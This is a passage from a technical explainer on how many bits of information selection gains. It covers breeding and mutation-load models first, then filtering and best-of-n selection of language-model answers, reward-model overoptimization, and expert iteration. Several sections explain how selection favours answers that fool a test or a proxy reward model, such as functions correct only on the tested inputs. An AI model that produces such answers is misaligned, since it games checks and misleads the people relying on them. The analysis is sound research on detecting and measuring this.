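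Without recombination or mutation, ten rounds could at best keep the descendants of the best animal in every 1,024. These would have about 170 more good versions than the original average. With recombination the gain is about 400. If the process continued, nearly every site would have the good version after about 200 rounds, a shift of 10,000 bits, or 50 bits per round. An asexual population would need at least 10,000 rounds for the same shift. For other genome sizes, the average with recombination is about half of √G bits per round, so MacKay's result is of the right order even when we measure the gain by KL divergence.

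These figures assume a very large population and complete reshuffling in every round. Real offspring have only two parents, so good versions found together in one parent often stay together. If each offspring inherits each site at random from one of its two parents, ten rounds add about 320 good versions instead of 400, and the shift is about 30 bits. This is still more than 20 bits, the sum of the ceilings after doubling each one because both parents are selected. Sites close together on a chromosome reshuffle more slowly, which reduces the gain further.

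In a small population, many good versions disappear by chance. With 100 parents per generation, each good version has roughly an 83% chance of eventually taking over, according to Robertson's formula from the breeding calculations. The final shift is then about 3,500 bits instead of 10,000.

The example also leaves out luck in survival, which would reduce the gain as low heritability does in a herd.

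### Removing harmful mutations

Mutation keeps damaging genes that selection has already improved, so part of the selection in each generation only restores what was there before. In an asexual population where L sites matter and each mutates with probability μ, a fraction e^(−Lμ) of the offspring have no new mutation at these sites. Keeping only these offspring uses Lμ/ln 2, or 1.44 Lμ, bits per generation. With 10 million sites and a mutation rate of 10^-8, this is 0.14 bits. If selection keeps half the offspring, at most 0.86 bits remain for new adaptations. According to Watkins, nothing remains when L reaches ln(2)/μ, which is 69 million sites at this mutation rate.

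Yudkowsky used a similar calculation in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to derive a 25-megabyte limit on meaningful human DNA. He relied on a rule called "one mutation, one death". A mutation that always kills its carrier causes one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death, so on average it also causes one. Maintaining a site therefore takes the same amount of selection whether the site is vital or only slightly useful. Assuming about 1 bit of selection per generation and an error rate of 10^-8 per base, he concluded that selection could maintain about 10^8 bases, which is 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

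Yudkowsky expected the number of bits that selection can maintain to be proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the mutation probability. To check this, he wrote a program in which each pair of parents had four children, their genes recombined at random, and the best half of the population survived. With a mutation probability of 0.1, he expected selection to maintain 10 bits, but it maintained about 20. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program, ran it with 1,000 animals and 1,000 sites, and found that the number of sites selection could maintain was proportional to 1/μ². Another reader removed sexual reproduction from the program and got the 1/μ relationship.

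Yudkowsky, in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, traces the error to the assumption that a death removes only one mutation. Animals with many harmful mutations are the most likely to die, so each death removes more harmful mutations than the average animal carries. If the animals carry n harmful mutations on average, the standard deviation is about √n, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8√n. Selection can therefore balance about 0.8√n new harmful mutations per animal in each generation.

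In one of Wei Dai's results, with a mutation rate of 0.005, an average of 947 of the 1,000 sites stayed good. The average animal carried 53 harmful mutations and gained about 4.7 new ones per generation. The standard deviation in the number of harmful mutations per animal was about 7, so removing the worse half eliminated roughly as many mutations as each generation added.

For a mutation rate of 10^-8, 1/μ² is 10^16, far more than the 3 × 10^9 bases in the human genome, so the corrected argument gives no useful limit on how much human DNA could matter. This doesn't show that most of it does matter, and Yudkowsky still thinks some limit is likely, partly because the genome turned out to have only about 25,000 genes.

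Watkins derived the same 1/μ² relationship in a model that measures how many bits a geneticist could send in the genome of a single fly. For very long genomes and truncation selection that keeps half of the flies, his formula gives 0.115/μ² bits. With a mutation rate of 0.001, this is 115,000 bits, compared with 693 bits for a short genome in which every site has to be correct. For asexual flies, the limit is on the order of ln(N)/μ, where N is the population size, so increasing the population hardly raises it.

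The large figure requires a genome in which selection determines each site only weakly. With a million sites and a mutation rate μ of 0.001, the good version is present at only 69% of sites, but the million sites together contain about 100,000 bits. The population must also be larger than about 1/(4μ), which is 250 flies at this mutation rate but 25 million animals at a rate of 10^-8. Watkins does not know whether genomes with so little information at each site would evolve naturally. His calculation gives the most information that selection could maintain under the most favourable kind of fitness.

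### Does fitness add up?

Worden replied to MacKay in 2022, arguing that no real species has strictly additive fitness. Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, which is not a sum of separate contributions from the DNA bases that encode it. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if a single enzyme is missing. An eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together, so he compares fitness to a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

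Multiplication alone would not change MacKay's result. Truncation selection depends only on how the animals rank, and they rank in the same order whether each good version multiplies fitness by 1.01 or adds a fixed amount. The objection is stronger when a missing part makes the others useless, because a version that is good in one animal can then be worthless in another. This dependence of one site's effect on the versions at other sites is called epistasis.

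In Worden's example, a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. Evolution is very unlikely to produce it all at once, so it arises in ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At first, one animal in 16 has the traits for a given stage by chance, and these traits take about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to speed up the spread of a trait.

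But recombination can let all ten traits spread at the same time, since animals with different traits can mate and have offspring with both. If each trait is useful without the others, all ten reach half the population in about 130 generations, or 0.3 bits per generation. If each trait is useful only after the previous one, they must spread in sequence, and Worden's figure is correct. The dispute depends largely on how much epistasis there is.

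*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* describes an extreme case from the NK model, a mathematical model of fitness with adjustable epistasis. A population starts with one random genotype and adopts beneficial mutations one at a time until no single change can improve it. With no epistasis, it always reaches the best possible genotype, changing about 75% of the sites. With maximal epistasis, where every site affects every other, a population with a genome of 5 million sites stops after about 17 changes.

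Any further mutation then reduces fitness, so selection protects all 5 million sites. A list of the 17 changes would take only about 400 bits, and selection has never altered the rest of the sequence, but counting 2 bits for every protected site would give 10 million bits. The same method would give 49 megabytes for humans, because selection protects at least 7% of a 700-megabyte genome. Such counts are unreliable because epistasis is widespread in real organisms.

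Real species lie between the two extremes. The high-oil maize had gained an estimated 216 bits by the time its ceilings added up to 176, which is some evidence that Worden's limit is too strict for traits that depend on many genes with small effects. Breeding provides no evidence for gains of thousands of bits per generation.

Worden has applied his limit to the human brain. Animals with brains have existed for about 100 million generations. At 1 bit per generation, with a tenth of the total going to the nervous system, selection could have put at most 10 million bits into the design of any brain. The human brain has been growing rapidly for only 2 million years, less than 1% of that time, so he concludes that we share about 99% of our brain design with other primates. This does not follow even if his limit is correct, because he divides one upper limit by another. The earlier gains could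 have been far below their limit and the recent ones close to theirs, which would make the human share larger than 1%.

### A bound that allows for recombination

Hledík and colleagues proved that a whole population can gain at most kNC bits per generation, and this limit also holds with any amount of epistasis. C is the shift that selection causes in each parent, which they call the cost of selection. In the example with 10,000 sites, C is 1 bit, so the limit for a million animals with two parents each is 2 million bits per generation, far above the average gain of 50 bits.

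The proof compares whole histories of a population with and without selection, and it calculates the divergence between them in two ways:

1. Start with the divergence between the initial populations, then add the effect of selection in each generation. Each of these effects is at most kNC.
2. Start with the divergence between the final populations, then add the divergence between the routes that lead to the same final population.

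Both calculations give the same total, and the divergence between routes cannot be negative, so the information gained is at most the sum of the effects of selection. If the sum is larger, the extra bits measure how much selection changed the route without changing the outcome.

This is why weak selection comes closest to the limit. The table shows a beneficial gene that starts as a single copy in an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it would spread to the whole population 1% of the time. The first three rows use standard approximations for small advantages.

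| Advantage of the gene | Chance that it takes over | Information gained | Limit (N × total cost) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.009 bits | 0.009 bits | 95% |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.08 bits | 0.10 bits | 77% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.19 bits | 0.31 bits | 62% |
| Only the carrier reproduces | 100% | 6.64 bits | 664 bits | 1% |

Strong selection gains more information in total, but most of its cost only makes the gene spread faster. When only the carrier reproduces, the gene takes over in one generation, which would almost never happen by chance. The final population would look the same if the gene had taken a hundred generations. Selection this strong gains only 1 bit per unit of cost. With very weak selection, the gain approaches N bits per unit of cost, which is 100 here. Hledík and colleagues attribute the much stricter limits of Kimura and Worden to calculations that ignored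 chance.

Selection can waste less by weakening as the gene spreads, because a common gene is unlikely to disappear. Even then, the gain never exceeds the limit.

### What it costs to keep information

Hledík and colleagues have no general bound on how much information a given cost can maintain once mutation and selection are in balance, but they calculated the amount for a site with two versions. If selection is strong enough to remove every harmful mutation immediately, each unit of cost maintains ln(2)/μ bits. This is equivalent to the 1.44μ bits per site in the asexual calculation above.

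Weak selection without much mutation maintains about N/μ bits per unit of cost. In a population of 100 with a mutation rate of 10^-4, this is about a million bits, compared with 6,900 under strong selection. If s is the advantage of the good version, weak selection gives a site

N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits of information at a cost of Nμs²/(2 ln 2) bits per generation.

Dividing one by the other gives N/μ. Little selection is needed because most of the time every individual has the same version of the site, so there are no differences to select between. When both versions are present, a small advantage slightly raises the chance that the better one takes over. Whichever version takes over then remains until another mutation spreads.

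They tested this with a simulated population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 freely recombining sites. The good version of each site raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information, or 0.088 bits per site, which corresponds to good versions at about two thirds of the sites. The cost of selection was 0.0012 bits per generation, so selection maintained 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 that the theory predicts. Selection acted on both parents, so the limit on the gain, kNC, was about 0.1 bits per generation. Over the 200,000 recorded generations, the limit on the total gain grew by about 19,000 bits, while the information stayed at 88 bits.

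Stronger selection was less efficient, partly because a good version was often lost when the individual carrying it also had bad versions at other sites. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every cost of selection.

Hledík and colleagues also calculated how quickly humans could have gained information under ideal conditions. With an effective population of 10,000, selection on both parents and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that adds up to 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of what the human genome could store. Gaining that much at 1 bit per generation would take 600 million generations. They think humans are unlikely to have come near this limit, because some of the selection was probably strong and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier adaptations.

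## Estimating the gain when filtering a language model's answers

Keeping only the answers that pass a fixed test gains exactly log2(1/w) bits on a prompt, where w is the pass rate on that prompt. This is the most the log2(1/p) bound allows. If one sampled Python function in 1,000 passes its tests, filtering gains 9.97 bits, and finding a passing function takes 1,000 samples on average. Each further bit doubles the number of samples.

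Usually we have to estimate the pass rate from the samples. When passes are rare, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 1.44/√k bits, where k is the number of answers that passed. The error is about 0.14 bits with 100 passes and nearly half a bit with 10, and with only one or two passes the estimate is little more than a guess.

### More samples for the same prompt

Some programs have to print an answer even if nothing passes. Suppose a program samples n functions and prints one that passes, or a random one if none pass. The table shows the gain at a pass rate of 1 in 1,000.

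| n | Chance that at least one passes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.50 bits |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.35 bits |
| 3,000 | 95% | 9.19 bits |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.96 bits |

Sampling more than 10,000 answers adds less than 0.01 bits, because by then at least one answer is nearly certain to pass, and the test can't distinguish between answers that pass.

If the program prints nothing when all n functions fail, the gain among the functions it does print is the full 9.97 bits, whatever n is. A larger n only raises the number of prompts that get an answer.

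If none of the sampled answers to a prompt pass, there is no gain to measure, even though log2(1/w) grows without limit as the pass rate w approaches zero. The model may still be able to solve the problem. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 samples contains no pass 37% of the time. If none of n samples pass, we can say with 95% confidence only that the pass rate is below about 3/n.

### Pooling prompts

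An overall pass rate can hide how much the filter's effect varies between prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a set are easy, with a pass rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 1%. A program that samples equally from all of them and keeps every passing answer will keep 45.5% of the answers, which gives a gain of 1.14 bits.

Most of this gain comes from a change in the mix of prompts, not from better answers. Easy prompts supplied half of the samples but 98.9% of the kept answers, which accounts for 0.913 bits. By the chain rule, the remaining 0.223 bits are the average shift in the answers to a given prompt. The answers to a hard prompt shift by 6.64 bits, but hard prompts supply only 1.1% of the answers the program keeps.

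Keeping a fixed number of answers per prompt avoids this problem. If the program samples each prompt until one answer passes, the kept answers come equally from easy and hard prompts, and the average shift is 3.40 bits, about 15 times as much. This takes 50.6 samples per kept answer instead of 2.2. A limit of 100 samples per prompt would leave 37% of the hard prompts without an answer and bring back a shift of 0.04 bits towards easy prompts.

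Pooling matters most when developers train a model on the kept answers, because the training set is then almost entirely problems the model could already solve. Judging a published gain therefore requires the pass rate for each prompt. If every prompt had a pass rate of 45.5%, the gain would also be 1.14 bits, but all of it would come from selecting among answers.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

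Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a test accepts all the right answers but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones. That is 5.95% of the answers, so this round of selection can gain at most 4.07 bits, but only 17% of the accepted answers are right.

To find how many bits concern correctness, treat all right answers as one outcome and all wrong answers as another, as with tied scores. The share of right answers goes from 1% to 17%, which is a shift of about 0.48 bits. What happens to the other 3.6 bits depends on the kind of error:

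- If the same wrong answers always pass, the program really does gain 4.07 bits, and 3.6 of them describe which wrong answers can fool the test. A function that returns correct results only for the inputs in the test would be an example.
- If the test accepts wrong answers at random, perhaps because it sometimes crashes and reports a pass, the whole gain is 0.48 bits.

If the test's errors are random, running it twice independently would let through 0.25% of the wrong answers instead of 5%, so 80% of the kept answers would be right. If the same wrong answers pass every time, the second run changes nothing. Sampling more answers instead of rerunning the test doesn't help with either kind of error, because each accepted answer still has a 17% chance of being right.

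False acceptances reduce the gain most when right answers are rare. In the table, the error rate stays at 5% while the share of right answers before filtering varies.

| Right before filtering | Ceiling | Bits about correctness | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 95% |
| 10% | 2.79 | 1.44 | 69% |
| 1% | 4.07 | 0.48 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 4.29 | 0.06 | 2% |

As the problems get harder, the ceiling rises, while the bits about correctness first rise and then fall almost to zero. On a very hard problem the ceiling approaches log2(20), or 4.32 bits, because nearly all the answers that pass are wrong, and only 1 in 20 wrong answers passes. A high log2(1/p) on hard problems may therefore be a sign of a bad test.

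The opposite error, rejecting right answers, mainly wastes samples. If a test rejects all the wrong answers and a random half of the right ones, the kept fraction falls from 1% to 0.5% and the ceiling rises from 6.64 to 7.64 bits, but the gain is still 6.64 bits. If the test rejects that half because of their format, selection does gain the extra bit, but it is a gain in format and not in correctness.

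A small audit is enough to estimate how many bits a filter gains about correctness. Suppose experts grade 200 random answers from the model and 200 random answers that the filter kept, and find that 10% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. The shift in correctness is 1.08 bits. If the filter keeps one answer in ten, this is about a third of the 3.32-bit maximum. The same audit works for any method of selection, including those that use scores instead of a pass mark.

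### Learned reward models

Few tasks have a test as clear as running a program. For summaries, advice or conversation, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer. Its training data are pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. When best-of-n sampling selects the answer with the highest score, part of the resulting shift is toward answers that the reward model overrates.

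The simplest case resembles selection on a trait with low heritability. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. The winner of a best-of-16 batch is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in score but 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in quality. At most half of the 2.65-bit gain concerns quality.

Errors of this kind waste bits but never make a larger n harmful, since a higher score still means higher expected quality. In experiments, however, quality often falls as n grows past a certain point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" model) to label pairs of answers in place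 of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured the gold score of the winners.

For best-of-n sampling, the average gold score followed the curve

R = d (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, R is the improvement over the original model, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) At twice that distance, or four times the divergence, the whole improvement has disappeared.

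If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above the original average. The peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or 9.0 bits, and best-of-n reaches it at about n = 1,400. Selecting beyond 9.0 bits lowers the gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When the researchers used a model five times as large to write the answers, the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

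They attribute the α term partly to ordinary noise. They attribute the β term mostly to strict selection finding answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful.

One example from the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge", so the gold model is an imperfect judge too. The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, not any difference between the gold model and what people want.

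Their results are also a reason not to compare methods by bits alone. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to start lowering it. A model can also change in ways that affect neither score, which raises the divergence without any benefit.

### Coverage and the best value of n

The proof of the ceiling helps explain why a larger n can do harm. Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as common, so a reward model's mean squared error is at most n times as large on the winners as on ordinary answers. If its root-mean-square error is ε on ordinary answers, it is at most ε√n on the winners.

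Rare scoring mistakes can bring the error close to this limit. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and is perfect except that it gives the top score to one worthless answer in 1,000. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.03. The selected answer is worthless in 1.6% of best-of-16 batches, but in 63% of batches with n = 1,000 and 99% with n = 5,000.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) account for both this risk and the benefit of a larger n. They compare best-of-n with a better distribution of answers, π*. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how easily the original model could produce answers from π*. It is the average, over answers drawn from π*, of how many times more probable each answer is under π* than under the original model. A low C means good coverage, and the logarithm of C is the Rényi divergence of order 2. If π* is the distribution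 of answers that pass a perfect filter with pass rate w, C is 1/w.

If scores lie between 0 and R, best-of-n falls short of π* in average quality by at most a constant times

R C ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

once n is large enough compared with C. The first term falls as n grows, because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises, because the reward model's errors matter more. The best n is proportional to the two-thirds power of R C ln(R/ε)/ε.

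Huang and colleagues prove that even at the best n, best-of-n can fall short by an amount roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method falls short in proportion to ε. Halving the reward model's error would remove only about 37% of the shortfall under best-of-n, compared with half under the best method. This difference disappears when answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n is then close to optimal with n a few times 1/w, although a much larger n can still do harm.

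Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws a batch of answers to set a threshold λ. It then accepts an answer with probability proportional to r − λ, where r is the answer's score, and rejects any answer that scores below λ. A parameter β controls how strict the selection is. No answer becomes more than about (R − λ)/β times as common, so the shift can't exceed about log2((R − λ)/β) bits, however many answers the program draws. With best-of-n, drawing more answers always allows a larger shift.

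The researchers tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in a general knowledge test (MMLU). They drew 20,000 answers per question and simulated each method by sampling from them. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for one small model, Phi-3-Mini, with best-of-8,192 first and InferenceTimePessimism second.

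| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

The best-of-n formula gives an upper limit of 11.6 bits for every best-of-8,192 result in the table. On GSM8K, choosing among 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the weakest reward model and raised it by 13.1% with the strongest.

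The comparison between the two methods is less clear. Many differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point on GSM8K but 4 to 6 points on the other tests. The researchers also chose the best β for their own method but fixed n at 8,192, where best-of-n may already be past its peak.

### Average quality or win rate

Whether best-of-n needs replacing depends partly on how we judge the results. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that average quality is often the wrong measure. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody observes a true numerical score. Squared error has a related problem, because doubling every score changes the error without changing which answer scores higher.

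They therefore judge the reward model by how often it disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary answers, and best-of-n by its win rate. They prove that, on these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal and InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse. They also read the earlier experiments as mostly favouring best-of-n once n is tuned, because it either performed better or needed fewer samples.

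The two sets of proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions and measure different things. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer that is slightly worse than its rival. That may be reasonable for choosing between drafts of a poem. In medical advice, one very bad answer can outweigh many small improvements, so average quality is the better measure, provided the scores reflect the harm.

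Changing the measure does not remove the danger of a large n either. The reward model that overrates one worthless answer in 1,000 disagrees with the truth on only about 0.2% of ordinary pairs, yet best-of-5,000 would return a worthless answer nearly every time. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises answers whose frequency selection would increase too much, and they prove that its win rate does not fall as n grows.

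Another remedy is to combine several reward models. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, according to earlier work reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). That paper instead develops a cautious selection rule for a single reward model, which does not need to be retrained.

### How many bits a reward model can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons can withstand stricter selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that includes both the divergence and the amount of training data. In their model, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a data set contains M comparisons. Let g be the share of answers that are suitable for a given prompt. If selection shifts the answers by at most K nats, the average improvement is at most

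σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2gM) } ).

The part with K is the same square-root limit that applies to selection intensity in breeding. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. On average, about 2gM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and the limit is roughly the gain from picking the best of them.

When gM is large, doubling the number of comparisons adds 1 bit to the second part of the limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which the achievable improvement grows with the logarithm of g√(2M), so doubling the comparisons adds half a bit. Either way, using 3 more bits of selection requires at least 8 times as many comparisons. Selection beyond what the data support increases divergence but not expected quality.

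They tested how the improvement depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of answers for each, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed the square root of ln(M) almost exactly, with an R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of 0.992. A curve proportional to ln(M) fit nearly as well, at 0.990, while the square root of M reached only 0.803. The data therefore rule out rapid growth, but for this proxy they barely distinguish between the two slow curves. For the larger proxies, the square root of ln(M) was more clearly the better fit.

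Human judgements are less consistent than these labels, so the researchers also made the gold model's choices partly random, which changed about a third of the labels. R² then fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, below the 0.97 to 0.99 that the abstract reports, and ln(M) fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

The peaks in this experiment are also the best case for best-of-n, because the researchers used the gold scores to choose n. A developer with only the proxy scores cannot find the peak, since those scores keep rising as n grows. Finding it requires judgements that were not used to train the reward model, such as an expert audit of the winning answers at several values of n.

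## Adding up rounds of expert iteration and best-of-n distillation

Suppose a model writes four answers to each of 10,000 maths prompts. A developer keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, trains the model on these winners, and repeats the process with the trained model. If training copied the distribution of winners exactly, five rounds would shift the model's answers by 8.56 bits, the same as picking the best of 1,024 answers from the original model. The log2(1/p) bound allows 2 bits per round, or 10 in total.

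Expert iteration got its name in 2017, when Thomas Anthony and colleagues trained a neural network to play the board game Hex by imitating moves that a slower tree search had chosen. STaR (2022) applied the method to written reasoning by training a model on its own reasoning that led to right answers. When the model failed a problem, it was given the right answer and had to write reasoning that led there. The given answer adds information that selection alone could not supply. ReST-EM (2023) alternated between filtering samples and training, and restarted training from the original model each round. The gains survive a restart because they are in the new training answers. Meta also trained its language model Llama 2 on best-of-n winners.

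### Why the rounds multiply

As before, let u be an answer's rank among the original model's answers.

1. The best of m answers ranks at or below u only if all m of them do, which has probability u^m.
2. A model that has copied these winners exactly writes an answer of rank u or lower with probability u^m.
3. The best of n answers from the new model ranks at or below u only if all n do, which has probability (u^m)^n = u^(nm).

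The best of nm answers from the original model also has this distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-n^M. The rule requires the same scorer in every round, but it holds even if answers repeat.

There are several ways to reach best-of-1,024:

| Rounds | n in each round | Samples per prompt | Training runs |
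|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

Each round requires a training run, and sampling for the next round can't start until that run finishes. Reducing n from 4 to 2 doubles the number of runs needed and saves no samples. Once training is complete, the model needs only one sample per answer.

The divergences of the five rounds, each measured from the model before that round, add up to only 4.6 bits. The total shift of 8.56 bits is much closer to the sum of the ceilings, for the same reason as in the blue-eyed animals example.

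A flawed reward model does as much damage over five rounds of best-of-4 as in one round of best-of-1,024, so keeping n small in each round doesn't protect against its errors.

### What the winners reveal about the judge

The 8.56 bits measure how far the answer to one prompt has moved. The information the training data contain about the judge, meaning the reward model, test or person that picks the winners, is a separate total. Each choice of one winner out of n adds at most log2(n) bits to it. With 10,000 prompts and n = 16, that is at most 40,000 bits in a round, while the answer to each prompt shifts by at most 2.65 bits.

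Doubling the number of prompts doubles the first figure and leaves the second unchanged. The limit on information about the judge also adds up over rounds, so five rounds at n = 4 and one round at n = 1,024 can each reveal up to 100,000 bits from 10,000 prompts. A judge who ranked all 16 answers instead of naming the best could supply up to log2(16!), or about 44 bits, per prompt.

The data usually reveal far less than the limit, because most winners only confirm what earlier ones showed. Suppose a judge always prefers the shortest answer or always prefers the longest, and the developer doesn't know which. The winner on the first prompt reveals the preference, which is 1 bit, and the other 9,999 add no information about the judge. Copying the winners can still shift every answer by 2.65 bits.

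### Weights and generalisation

Neither total predicts how many of a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) will change, because ordinary training adjusts nearly all of them, however little information the data contain.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, showed how few bits are necessary. They froze an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained only 13 numbers that set how far its weights move in fixed random directions. These numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. The training used 7,500 problems, four samples per problem and three passes, so the checker produced 90,000 pass-or-fail results. The 13 numbers could store at most 208 bits of the information in those results.

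The size of the improvement depends on the test conditions. In another experiment in the same paper, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8%. Some of the larger jump may therefore come from learning the expected answer format. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 91.7%. Training the 13 numbers raised the average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and full training raised it to 55.2%.

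A small change in the weights can also cause a large shift in the answers. A single stored bit could switch a model from English to French, which would shift every long answer by hundreds of bits.

Neither total shows how well the model will handle new prompts. Two models can shift equally far on the training prompts, one because it has learned to check its arithmetic and the other because it has memorised the winning answers. Memorisation can also push the shift on a training prompt far above the ceiling. If the original model had a 1 in 2^100 chance of writing a particular solution and the trained model always reproduces it word for word, the shift on that prompt is 100 bits, even though the judge chose the solution from only four answers.

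The number of bits needed to store an update does say something about generalisation. ddkang, in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, describes a method that first trains a large model without restrictions and then trains a small update to imitate it. Only the small update, a few kilobytes in size, counts towards the bound. In the simplest bound of this type, if a developer uses m problems to choose an update of K bits, then with 95% confidence its true accuracy is at most

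√( (K ln 2 + 3) / (2m) )

below its accuracy on those problems. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this is 10 percentage points. For an update of 1,000 bytes it is 61 points, which is almost useless, so larger updates need far more problems or a sharper bound. The calculation also assumes that the original model had not already seen the problems.

### Copying the winners

Real training never reproduces the winners' distribution exactly, because the model usually sees only one winner per prompt and must generalize from winners on other prompts. Suppose that with n = 4, the trained model draws half of its answers from the winners' distribution and half from the previous model's. No answer can then become more than 2.5 times as common in a round, so five rounds can gain at most 6.6 bits, compared with 10 if training copied the winners' distribution exactly.

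The kind of error depends on the training method. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, was used for Llama 2 and raises the probability of the winning texts. It minimises the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the trained model. This divergence is large if the model rarely produces some kind of winner, so training spreads the model's answers widely, and some may be poor.

Minimising the divergence in the other order penalises answers that best-of-n would rarely select. The model may then produce only one kind of good answer. For example, if half of the best summaries are short and factual and half are long and lively, it may write only short ones.

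Sessa and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the two divergences. They tested this with n = 8 on one-sentence summaries of news articles, comparing equal weights with each divergence alone. Equal weights kept both divergences low. The summaries ranked about as high as with the second divergence alone, and clearly higher than with supervised fine-tuning.

The second divergence can be minimised without drawing a best-of-n winner for every training step. Sessa and colleagues show that minimising it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of ln(u), where u is the answer's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a penalty of 1/(n−1) per nat of divergence from the original model. The reward is −0.01 at u = 0.99, −0.69 at u = 0.5 and −4.6 at u = 0.01, so it does more to discourage bad answers than to encourage excellent ones.

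Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise only this second divergence. In experiments on summaries and controlled text generation, best-of-n worked best, and their trained model, which draws one sample per answer instead of n, came closest to it. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the worst answer in each batch as well as the best. Knowing both can give up to log2(n(n−1)) bits about the judge, which at n = 8 is 5.8 bits, compared with 3 from the best answer alone. The resulting models had high win rates and changed little in ways unrelated to the score.

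Sessa and colleagues also tested whether rounds add up. They compared models trained to copy best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 directly with models that repeatedly copied best-of-2 or best-of-4 of a recent version of themselves. The directly trained models stopped improving, with the smallest n levelling off first. The models trained by repeated copying kept improving, and at a given divergence from the original model, their answers ranked about as high as those of the directly trained models. This matches the composition rule's prediction but does not show that the copying was exact.

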